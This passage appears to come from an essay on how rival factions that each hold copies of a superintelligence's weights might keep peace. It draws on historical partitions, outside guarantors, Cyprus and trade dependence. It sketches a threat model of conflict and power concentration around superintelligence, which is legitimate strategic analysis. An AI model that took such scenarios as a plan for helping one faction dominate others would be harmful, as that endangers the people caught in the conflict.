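Governments have little experience of dividing something that both sides can keep whole. Russia and Ukraine could trade ships after dividing the Black Sea Fleet, and the Czechs could hand back Slovakia's gold. Factions that had each taken a superintelligence's weights could not reverse the division this way, because a faction could hand back the weights and still keep a copy.

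Outside guarantees have worked better when somebody was willing to enforce them. Walter's *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* (1997) found that negotiations to end civil wars between 1940 and 1990 always succeeded if an outside power agreed to enforce the terms, and usually failed if none did. Among the countries with peacekeepers in Chapman and Roeder's data, peace survived in 64% of those that stayed whole and 80% of those that split, although the second figure comes from only five cases. The Budapest Memorandum had powerful signatories, but nobody had promised to enforce it, and one of the signatories eventually attacked Ukraine.

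Outsiders can also cause conflict. On Cyprus, Turkey's threat to invade helped stop the fighting between Greek and Turkish Cypriots in 1964. In 1974, officers from Greece staged a coup there, Turkey invaded, and the island has been divided ever since. Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl think that in many cases where partition is credited with keeping the peace, neighbouring countries may be the reason for it. For example, Turkey's army is far stronger than the Cypriot one, and India lies between Pakistan and Bangladesh.

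Small countries get some protection even without a guarantor. James Fearon argues in *Separatist Wars, Partition, and World Order* (2004) that since the 1950s the major powers have kept to an unspoken bargain not to change borders by force, which works a little like an arms-control agreement. Russia has since broken it in Ukraine, and no similar bargain has ever covered chips or galaxies. If the factions had the only superintelligences, no stronger outsider could act as guarantor, so they would have to build one themselves, with all the difficulties of a common enforcer.

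Mutual dependence doesn't reliably keep former partners at peace. It has probably kept Microsoft and OpenAI civil, and the Czechs and Slovaks went on trading after they split. But Russia seized Crimea in 2014, even though about half of the gas it sold to Europe the year before had crossed Ukraine. Dependence also tends to fade, because each side has a reason to find alternatives. Russia built pipelines around Ukraine, and Microsoft is building its own models. A faction with a superintelligence to design the replacements might stop needing its rival within months.
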